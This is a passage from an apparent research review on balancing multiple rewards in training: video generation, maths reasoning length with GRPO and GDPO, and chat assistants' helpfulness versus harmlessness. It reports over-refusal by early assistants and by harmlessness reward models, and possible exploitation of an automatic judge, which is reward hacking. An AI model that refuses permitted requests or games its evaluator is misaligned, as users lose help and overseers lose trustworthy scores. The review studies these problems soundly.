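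Other comparisons in the reward experiment are less certain. The moving weights beat equal weights by 5.4 points, but the interval just includes zero. They beat the match-only reward on match by 11 videos and the physics-only reward on physics by 8. The claim that one rewriter outperformed both specialists depends on those 19 videos. The evidence of conflict is not much stronger, since match-only training lowered the physics count by 15 videos and physics-only training lowered the match count by 20. None of these comparisons accounts for variation between training runs.

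On the other three generators, the joint rate rose by 2.4, 5.0 and 2.6 points. (The "up to 16.8%" in Wu and colleagues' abstract is the 5.0-point gain divided by the starting rate of 29.8%.) Each gain alone could be chance, but all three were positive, with an average of 3.3 points and a standard error of about 1.7. Almost all of the improvement was in physics, as match rose by less than a point on two generators and stayed the same on the third. On CogVideoX-5B, PhyPrompt's joint rate was only one video in 500 better than that of GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task.

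A larger doubt is that the judge that supplied the reward very probably graded the test as well, because Wu and colleagues describe no human raters and list the VideoPhy-2 model among their generation and evaluation models. If so, the test scores would not show whether the rewriter had learned physics or had learned to exploit AutoEval's mistakes. The tests on other generators would not show this either, because the same judge's mistakes would affect them too.

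Evidence from elsewhere gives reason to worry about those mistakes:

- **Different videos:** Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVidBench*, had 15 people watch 120 videos of everyday tool use and answer questions about what happened. AutoEval's scores correlated with their answers at 0.23, 0.16, −0.06 and −0.18 for four generators.
- **Newer generators:** Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, found a correlation of 0.35 with people's overall ratings of videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. On videos from VideoPhy-2 itself, they found 0.45 for match and 0.42 for physics.
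- **Human pass rates:** In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, people passed 25.0% of CogVideoX-5B's videos and 10.5% of VideoCrafter2's on both counts. The automatic figures for original prompts in the PhyPrompt tests are 39.4% and 29.8%. The prompts and settings differ, but these gaps are several times as large as PhyPrompt's gains on the same generators.

The average scores in the PhyPrompt tests are too high to match the pass rates if ratings are whole numbers. With the original prompts, 55.8% of videos passed by scoring at least 4 for physics. Even if every passing video scored 5 and every other video scored 3, the average would be 4.12, but the reported average is 4.41. Either the judge gave fractional scores or the averages were calculated some other way, so the pass rates are safer to use.

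Some of the paper's claims also go beyond its results. It says all three versions of PhyPrompt beat the original prompts on every measure, but the smallest version scored 42.8% on matching the prompt, below the original prompts' 43.4%. It calls the two objectives "inherently conflicting" when introducing the reward, but its conclusion says they are "not inherently competing" under a suitable schedule.

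The second description fits the results better. Equal weights improved both objectives, and so did GPT-4o and PhyT2V. Of the four rewards, only the two that left out an objective made that objective worse.

### When simpler scenes score better on physics

If a physics score ignores the prompt, a model can raise it by generating videos with fewer opportunities for physical errors. Several groups have encountered a version of this problem while trying to improve physical accuracy without rewriting prompts.

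WMReward, the method in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), scores generated videos with a world model, which is trained on real footage to predict what comes next. The world model takes the start of a generated video and predicts the rest in an abstract form. The closer the video is to the prediction, the higher its reward. The method uses this reward to steer generation and to choose among eight candidates.

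With the generator MAGI-1, this raised the physics pass rate from 25.0% to 33.1% but lowered the prompt-match rate from 54.4% to 44.8%. The share of videos that met both criteria could have been anywhere from zero to 25.0% before and from zero to 33.1% after.

Human ratings showed less of a trade-off than the automatic judge's scores did. In comparisons of 100 videos, excluding ties, people preferred the WMReward version 59.3% of the time for physics and 50.5% of the time for matching the prompt. The loss in prompt matching may therefore be smaller than the automatic scores suggest.

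Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, use the generator itself as the judge. They add noise to a finished video and measure how well the generator predicts the change needed to remove it. A small error suggests that the video resembles the real footage in the generator's training data. Making 16 videos for each prompt and keeping the one with the best score had mixed effects on the VideoPhy-2 tests:

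| Generator and prompts | Selection | Match (%) | Physics (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo Wan2.2, standard | Random | 67.2 | 68.3 | 56.1 |
| | Proprio, whole video and motion | 64.2 | 74.9 | 56.4 |
| HunyuanVideo, hard | Random | 29.4 | 61.1 | 20.0 |
| | Proprio, moving regions only | 22.9 | 70.8 | 18.8 |
| | Proprio, whole video and motion | 28.9 | 71.7 | 25.0 |

In the first pair of rows, physics rose by 6.6 points, but the share of videos that passed both tests barely rose. The details of the score also matter. In the last two rows, both versions raised physics by about 10 points, but one lowered the joint rate and the other raised it. Each set has about 180 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

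Hassan and colleagues suggest that obeying physics and matching the prompt can conflict because a video that faithfully shows a complicated prompt contains difficult interactions, each of which is a chance for an error. A video that is less likely to break the laws of physics may simplify the action. They did not measure this explanation directly.

Their nearest test compares videos with similar amounts of motion. Among randomly selected videos, the third with the most motion had the lowest physics pass rate, 59.4%, against 77.4% for the middle third and 70.8% for the stillest. Proprio helped most among the stillest videos, where its selections had a pass rate 11.1 points higher than random ones. Its selections were 1.5 points higher in the middle third and 1.4 points lower in the third with the most motion. However, motion is only a rough guide to complexity, and some prompts call for a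 nearly still scene.

Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in WMReward. It can rank a video higher because its contents are easy to predict, even when another video shows more believable physics. In one example, it ranked a video of a cup visibly compressing under a load below a less plausible one.

Their correction uses still clips made by repeating single frames from each candidate. They measure the world model's prediction error on these clips, then subtract its error on the candidate video itself. This adjusts for how predictable the scene looks, so the comparison depends more on how things move. With three candidates per prompt from the generator MiniMax-H3, the joint rate was 59.8% for random selection, 61.1% for WMReward and 62.8% for the corrected score. On 180 prompts, the corrected score's lead over random selection is about five videos.

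The same issue arises when developers train the generator itself. In *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made two videos for each of 10,000 prompts and had an AI judge pick the one with better physics. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

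In 51.5% of the pairs, the video with better physics matched the prompt less well, according to an automatic measure. This would happen in about half of all pairs if the two qualities were unrelated, so they appear to be nearly independent. Meng and colleagues instead treat the result as a systematic conflict.

Their remedy gives less weight to pairs in which the two disagree. A pair gets full weight if the physically better video matches the prompt at least as well as the other. Otherwise, the weight is e^(ΔS/0.02), where ΔS is the physically better video's match score minus the other's, a negative number. A difference of 0.02 cuts the weight to 37%, and one of 0.06 cuts it to 5%. The first 1,000 of the 3,000 training steps leave out disagreeing pairs entirely.

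On VideoPhy-2's five-point scales, the average ratings before training were 3.073 for matching the prompt and 3.675 for physics. Ordinary DPO raised physics to 3.755 and left match at 3.073, so the feared loss of match did not appear on this test. The full method reached 3.130 for match and 3.775 for physics. These averages don't show whether more videos passed on both match and physics.

Developers can also change the measurement so that a generator can't raise its physics score by leaving out the difficult part of a scene. Pothiraj and colleagues break each prompt into yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics, with later questions depending on earlier ones. For a prompt about a grabber dropping a ball onto a pillow, the questions include whether there is a ball, whether the grabber releases it and whether the pillow gives way on impact. If the ball is missing, every question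 that depends on it counts as a no.

On the paper's own test videos, this score had a correlation of 0.48 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.35 for AutoEval. The correlation rose to 0.80 when people answered the questions in place of an AI model. The weak point is how well AI models recognize what happens in a video, since the best one answered only about 65% of the physics questions correctly.

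## Reasoning models: correct answers and short answers

The video results depended on an AI judge that makes many mistakes. Maths problems largely avoid that difficulty, because a program can check the final answer and count the tokens.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and long working makes them slower and more expensive to run. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, exceeds 4,000 tokens in 91.5% of its answers to AIME, an American competition for high-school students. To get correct answers within that limit, Liu and colleagues trained this model and two larger ones for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They ran the training once with GRPO and once with a modified version, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled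 Normalization Policy Optimization).

### What GRPO loses by adding rewards

GRPO first adds up each answer's rewards to get a total, R. It then compares the totals within the group of answers to one problem:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The advantage A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model towards answer i, or away from it if A_i is negative.

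Suppose a group has two answers. One is wrong and too long, and the other meets one of the two objectives, so their total rewards are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. In another group, the second answer is both correct and short, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1, so an answer that meets both objectives gets the same advantage as an answer that meets only one.

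GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. In the first group, one reward gives −1 and +1, and the other gives 0 because it is the same for both answers, so the advantages are −1 and +1. In the second group, both rewards give −1 and +1, so the advantages are −2 and +2. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps the two-to-one ratio but stops updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without this rescaling, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

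Adding rewards also hides differences within a group. Here are the advantages for an invented group of four, before GDPO's final rescaling:

| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | No | Yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | No | Yes | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | No | No | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO scores a correct but long answer the same as a wrong but short one. GDPO scores the correct, long answer higher, but only because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group. If two answers were correct and one were short, GDPO would score the short, wrong answer higher.

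Removing the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two-answer groups, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its inputs in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 76.3% of the time after GRPO, 80.7% after GDPO, and 0% after training without the division.

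### The easier reward rises first

With both methods, the 1.5B model's length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Shortening an answer is easier than solving a competition problem, because the model only has to stop sooner. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew longer.

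These are the AIME results after training, with 16 answers to each problem and a cap of 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8 | 91.5 |
| | GRPO | 23.1 | 10.8 |
| | GDPO | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7 | 71.3 |
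| | GRPO | 54.6 | 2.5 |
| | GDPO | 56.9 | 0.1 |

Every trained model lost some accuracy on AIME, although the smallest model lost almost none under GDPO. On easier problems there was often no loss at all. On the MATH test set, GDPO raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.2% and cut its over-long answers from 35.0% to 0.8%. Much of the text beyond 4,000 tokens was evidently not needed there. (The training also gave the model practice at maths, so the accuracy gain may not come from brevity.)

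Liu and colleagues conclude that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. GDPO did better on length in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, though many of the accuracy differences were under a point.

Accuracy alone also understates how much training improved the model. Before training, 8.5% of the 1.5B model's AIME answers were within the limit, so at most 8.5% were both correct and short. The bounds on the joint pass rate put that share between 12.3% and 23.1% after GRPO, and between 22.9% and 29.4% after GDPO. Both methods improved the joint rate, and GDPO very probably improved it more, since the two ranges barely overlap.

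### Why a smaller weight on length changed little

A developer who cares more about correctness might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1.

| Weight on length | GRPO: correct (%) | GRPO: over-long (%) | GDPO: correct (%) | GDPO: over-long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
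| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long AIME answers, which didn't rise steadily as the weight fell. Even at 0.25, the share stayed under 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in difficulty, which a weight can offset only if it is small enough.

Judging by the formulas, this happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total rewards. When every answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward differs between answers. Halving its weight then halves both the differences in total reward and the standard deviation, so the weight cancels out and the model gets the same push towards short answers as before.

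In GDPO the weight doesn't cancel, but a rare failure gets a very large penalty. For example, suppose half of a group's 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct answer, is too long. With equal weights, that answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −2.87, while a short, wrong answer gets −0.74. With a length weight of 0.5, the correct answer still scores slightly lower, at −0.94 against −0.87. Its advantage becomes positive only when the weight falls to about 0.25. The threshold varies between groups, but the penalty for being too long always grows as such answers become rarer.

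### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditioned reward, which gives 0 to a wrong answer of any length, 1 to a correct but long answer, and 2 to a correct and short one. When every answer in a group is wrong, there is no longer any reward for making them shorter. With this change, correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training.

The table shows the 7B model's AIME results with equal weights, with the possible range for answers that are both correct and short.

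| Training | Length reward | Correct (%) | Over-long (%) | Correct and short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4 | 85.6 | 0 to 14.4 |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2 | 2.1 | 48.1 to 50.2 |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 53.3 | 29.2 | 24.1 to 53.3 |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1 | 0.2 | 52.9 to 53.1 |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 57.7 | 12.3 | 45.4 to 57.7 |

Adding the condition raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and far fewer answers were too long than before training. The accuracy lost with the ordinary reward was therefore probably avoidable. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so if the test used one year's set, the lead over the untrained model is about 11 answers out of 480.

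The published figures don't show which of the two GDPO models gave more answers that were both correct and short, because the narrow range of possible values for the ordinary reward lies inside the wide range for the conditioned one. The result depends on how many of the conditioned model's over-long answers were correct, which would take one line of code to count. The conditioned reward did better if fewer than about 37% of them were correct, and worse if more than about 39% were. Over-long answers probably tend to come from harder problems and so to be wrong more often than the rest, which favours the conditioned reward.

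The ranges overlap on three of the four tests. The exception is Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, where the joint rate was at least 53.7% with the ordinary reward and at most 53.4% with the conditioned one, a very small loss.

The choice also depends on what happens to an answer that exceeds the limit. If the system cuts it off, the user gets nothing, and the joint rate is the right measure. If the longer answer just costs more, a 4.6-point gain in accuracy may be worth having 12% of answers run long.

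These results can't show whether the model learned to combine correctness with brevity. With the ordinary reward, 99.8% of the 7B model's answers were short, so the share that were both correct and short could hardly differ from the product of the two pass rates. With the conditioned reward, that product is 50.6%, but the actual share could be well above or below it.

Conditioning also made adjusting the weights more effective. As the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long AIME answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% under GRPO and from 12.3% to 32.8% under GDPO. In one comparison across all five maths tests, GDPO's separate normalisation made answers shorter but not more accurate. GRPO with a weight of 0.5 and GDPO with a weight of 1 both scored 70.4%, but 17.1% of GRPO's answers were over-long, against 4.9% of GDPO's.

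Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRPO*, also apply the preference for brevity to correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their 1.5B model cut length by 77% and lost 1.1% in performance. A rival method cut length by 68% and lost 4.3%.

### Conflicting results on separate normalisation

Other teams have since tested GDPO on maths and length, with very different results. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained two Qwen3 models and averaged the results over five maths tests:

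| Training | 4B: correct (%) | 4B: within limit (%) | 8B: correct (%) | 8B: within limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| Rewards summed, as in GRPO | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Rewards normalised separately | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

GDPO cut both models' accuracy to about half its level before training. The same method without the final rescaling of the batch, shown in the row above, did about as well as summing. This suggests that the rescaling caused the drop, although Liu and colleagues had found that it stabilised training. The runs may also have failed, since each row reports only one trained model. In the same team's tool-calling tests, GDPO was more accurate than summing at both model sizes.

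Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, used the same 7B model as Liu and colleagues but a much tighter length reward, which starts to fall at 1,024 tokens and reaches zero at 2,048. Average accuracy on four maths tests was 33.2% with GRPO, 42.6% with GDPO and 40.0% with their version of DVAO. GDPO's lead over GRPO is much larger than the variation between their training runs. Its lead over DVAO is less certain, but the results show no sign of the collapse that Jiang and colleagues reported.

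Wang and colleagues fault GDPO for continuing to optimize a reward that is already close to its maximum. Their GDPO models wrote 487 tokens on average, less than half the length at which the reward starts to fall. This fits the example above, in which the one long answer among 16 gets a very large penalty.

Their remedy multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's current average as a fraction of its maximum and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ at 0.75, a length reward that averages 95% of its maximum keeps about a tenth of its weight, and a correctness reward that averages 50% keeps about 60%. The weights therefore change with the model's progress, whereas those in the video experiments followed a fixed schedule. Average accuracy rose to 49.9% and average length to 856 tokens. In 15 separate comparisons on other models, the method was more accurate than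 GDPO in 12 but produced more over-long answers in 10.

It is less clear that the method improved on the untrained 7B model. Wang and colleagues report an average of 47.8% for that model, including 50% on AIME with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. But Liu and colleagues found that the same model went past 4,000 tokens on 85.6% of AIME answers, so few could have finished under such a cap. The comparisons between trained models don't depend on the untrained model's average.

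### Other ways to normalise

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's summed reward and change what it is divided by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward that varies over a large numerical range can dominate GRPO's divisor. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total variance although it is only weakly related to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

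A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / √(Σ_l Σ_m ρ_lm)

Here ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group, and a reward that doesn't vary counts as zero.

Like GRPO, CorrGRPO fails to distinguish the two groups in the two-answer example. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward varies, the divisor is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. When the totals are 0 and 2, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, the divisor is √4 = 2 and the advantages are again ±0.5. DVAO also gives both groups the same advantages, because it amounts to dividing the summed reward by the sum of the separate standard deviations.

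Yet both methods beat GDPO in their developers' tests. The loss of information that motivated GDPO may therefore matter less than how strongly each reward influences training. When only the length reward varies within a group, halving its weight halves the advantages in CorrGRPO, whereas in GRPO the change cancels out.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on code generation with seven rewards, including ones for running without errors, passing every test and speed. CorrGRPO beat GRPO at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points in the average share of programs that passed every test. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

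The clearest gain was on 228 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The 7B model solved 55 with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. But only 80.7% of its programs ran without errors after CorrGRPO training, compared with 85.5% after GRPO. More programs passed every check with CorrGRPO, even though fewer passed this one.

The same happened in tool calling. With Qwen2.5-7B, CorrGRPO scored lower than GRPO on function names (95.1% against 97.6%) and slightly lower on input names, but higher on input values (82.1% against 76.9%). The share of calls correct in every part rose from 63.4% with GRPO to 67.6% with CorrGRPO. GRPO was weakest on input values, so the improvement there outweighed the small losses elsewhere. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 71 prompts, in which case the gain would be three calls.

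### Rewards on different scales

The case for separate normalisation is stronger when the rewards use very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key. They rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other answers to the same problem, and answers written with high confidence. The confidence scores covered a larger numerical range, so when the team summed the rewards before normalising them, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement, and accuracy suffered. Separate normalisation reduced the imbalance, but training still broke down around step 240 until the team added another safeguard.

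In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) applied GDPO to image captioning. Their three rewards, which can each take any value from 0 to 1, measure whether a caption's statements are correct and refer to something visible, how much of a reference caption it covers, and how well it reads. They prove that GRPO loses information here too. With the other captions in the group held fixed, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 have the same effect as three scores of 0.5. They report that separate normalisation worked better than GRPO, which supports Liu and colleagues.

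BalCapRL was designed to avoid a trade-off seen in CapRL, an earlier captioning method. CapRL made a 3B model's captions more useful for answering questions about an image, raising its score on that measure from 70.0 to 82.6. But the model's score in head-to-head comparisons of caption quality fell from −34.0 to −50.6, and its captions became three times as long. BalCapRL raised the question-answering score only to 75.0, but it raised the quality score to −3.8. The two methods also use different rewards, so the improvement in quality can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

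BalCapRL also uses a conditioned reward, but whereas Liu and colleagues reward brevity only if the answer is correct, Ye and colleagues reward good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range of the reference caption's. The range has a lower limit too, because a caption can avoid mistakes by leaving things out.

Normalising rewards separately may not be enough to protect the harder objective. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that write several tokens at once, rewarding both correctness and speed. Separate normalisation made training steadier, but accuracy still declined gradually until they also trained the models to imitate their own correct outputs. They discarded any problem for which every sampled answer was wrong, because training on it would have rewarded only speed.

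*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes four attempts at GDPO-style training, none of which beat the existing method. One ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the four attempts are a poor test of the idea. The lesson drawn from them is to give secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. This change also helped most in Liu and colleagues' own AIME results.

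## Chat assistants: being helpful and avoiding harm

A program can check a maths answer, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply helps the user and whether it could help that user hurt somebody. These two criteria often favour different replies.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately for an assistant at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training then treated that reply as the worse one.

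Reward models trained mainly on judgements of either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because the most helpful reply to someone who wants to rob a bank is a detailed plan, which is also harmful. Reward models trained on both sets of judgements learned to favour helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did this better, and their performance depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

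### Where evasive answers came from

Many of Bai and colleagues' early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The assistant's scores on provocative prompts were near the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its scores on ordinary prompts were well inside that range.

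Their explanation is that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. The assistant only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be useful. The length reward in maths training rose first for a similar reason.

The data made this worse because crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so conversations deteriorated as they went on. The assistant learned what to avoid but saw few examples of good replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a provocation.

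### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A bare refusal contains nothing harmful or useful, so it can get a perfect score for harmlessness and zero for helpfulness. OpenAI's 2025 blog post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, but a program that refused every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic therefore also measures over-refusal, which is most likely when a harmless request sounds dangerous, like the earlier one about how to "kill" a Linux process.

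Even a low rate of needless refusals can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an assistant refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are needless.

### Safe-completion training

Refusal training teaches an assistant to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, show that a slight change in wording can change that decision. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance, and it gave full instructions. When they reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused to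 give the same information.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply. It has two stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A reasoning model receives a request together with the written safety policy for that type of request. It can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe examples. The assistant then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original request without the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.
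2. **Reinforcement learning.** One reward model scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product, r = h × s.

The table compares this reward with an equally weighted sum for some invented replies to a risky request.

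| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| General answer without the dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Full answer with borderline details | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The product is zero for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and for a bare refusal, however safe. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy. But the formula rules out a reply for being unsafe only if its safety score is zero, so a borderline answer can score higher than a fully safe one if it is helpful enough, as the last row shows.

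OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the assistant refused if the user seemed to want advice on breaking the law. The new policy bases the decision on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, so the assistant can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a harmful intention, the assistant should refuse to give even general information.

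### How it compared with refusal training

All the published comparisons come from OpenAI's own tests. Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were both similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in safety training. The models in the other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

For the human evaluation, outside reviewers saw both models' replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model wrote each reply and didn't see OpenAI's policy. The last row of the table comes from applying the bounds for two tests to the other two rows, assuming that both rows cover the same judgements.

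| Share of replies that reviewers judged | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| More helpful than the other model's (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |
| Both (%) | 17 to 30 | 43 to 53 | 17 to 32 | 46 to 56 |

In both pairs, the ranges for replies that were safe and more helpful don't overlap, so the gain in helpfulness can't have come entirely from unsafe replies. When asked which reply better balanced helping and avoiding harm, reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models much more often.

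Yuan and colleagues also had a reasoning model grade replies to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics. It graded the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised this grade by more than a point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on harmless prompts and those with unclear intent.

The grading scale explains some of that difference. A bare refusal gets 1, a reply that teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that offers concrete alternatives or part of an answer gets 3. An assistant can therefore gain a point or two on a malicious prompt by refusing more informatively. Those gains may be useful, but the smaller gains on harmless prompts are better evidence of whether an assistant refuses needlessly.

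In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was at least as safe as the other model except on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where it did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model's helpfulness grade was about half a point higher.

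GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on the biological prompts, and its unsafe replies were less harmful. The grader rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5's other improvements may explain some of that difference.

The reviewers' judgements are the most independent part of this evidence, although OpenAI recruited the reviewers and chose the prompts. The automatic grades depend more on OpenAI, which wrote the safety policy and the graders' instructions.

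The method can mean less direct help for professionals who have a legitimate reason to ask. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had supplied, and instead suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Some later work tries to improve how assistants refuse without changing which requests they refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the assistant towards explanations and constructive alternatives while it writes.

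### Conflict inside the reward model

Safe-completion training uses separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Using one reward model for both can cause a conflict between the two goals before the assistant's training begins.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this with Bai and colleagues' published preference data. They trained 54 reward models, using six small language models and three random seeds, on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both. They then tested how often each reward model gave the highest score to the best reply to a prompt.

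The next table shows the results as percentages. XSTest is a set of harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that sound alarming. The last two rows are unweighted means of the published task results.

| Test | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: prefers refusing harmful prompts | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest: prefers answering harmless prompts | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
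| Prefers refusing other dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Mean of 17 helpfulness tasks | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| Mean of 8 harmlessness tasks | 31 | 71 | 61 |

On average, the mixed models scored about 1 point below the helpfulness specialists on helpfulness tasks and 10 points below the harmlessness specialists on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova see this as substantial interference between the objectives. Among the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

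But the specialists are hard to use as a standard. The harmlessness models scored 98.7% on harmful XSTest prompts because they preferred a refusal for almost every prompt, including 94% of the harmless ones. If the two XSTest results count equally, each specialist averages 51% or 52%, close to the 50% expected from random choice, while the mixed models average 75%. The mixed models' clearest failure was on the other dangerous requests, where they preferred a refusal less than half the time.

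The conflict may also shrink as reward models get larger. On held-out preference data, the mixed version of SmolLM2 was about 6 points less accurate than the average of its two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The three sizes of GPT-2 showed no such trend. But Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, handled both objectives better.

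#### What switching off neurons showed

A neuron is a unit inside a network that produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each objective's data, then switched them off by setting their activations to zero.

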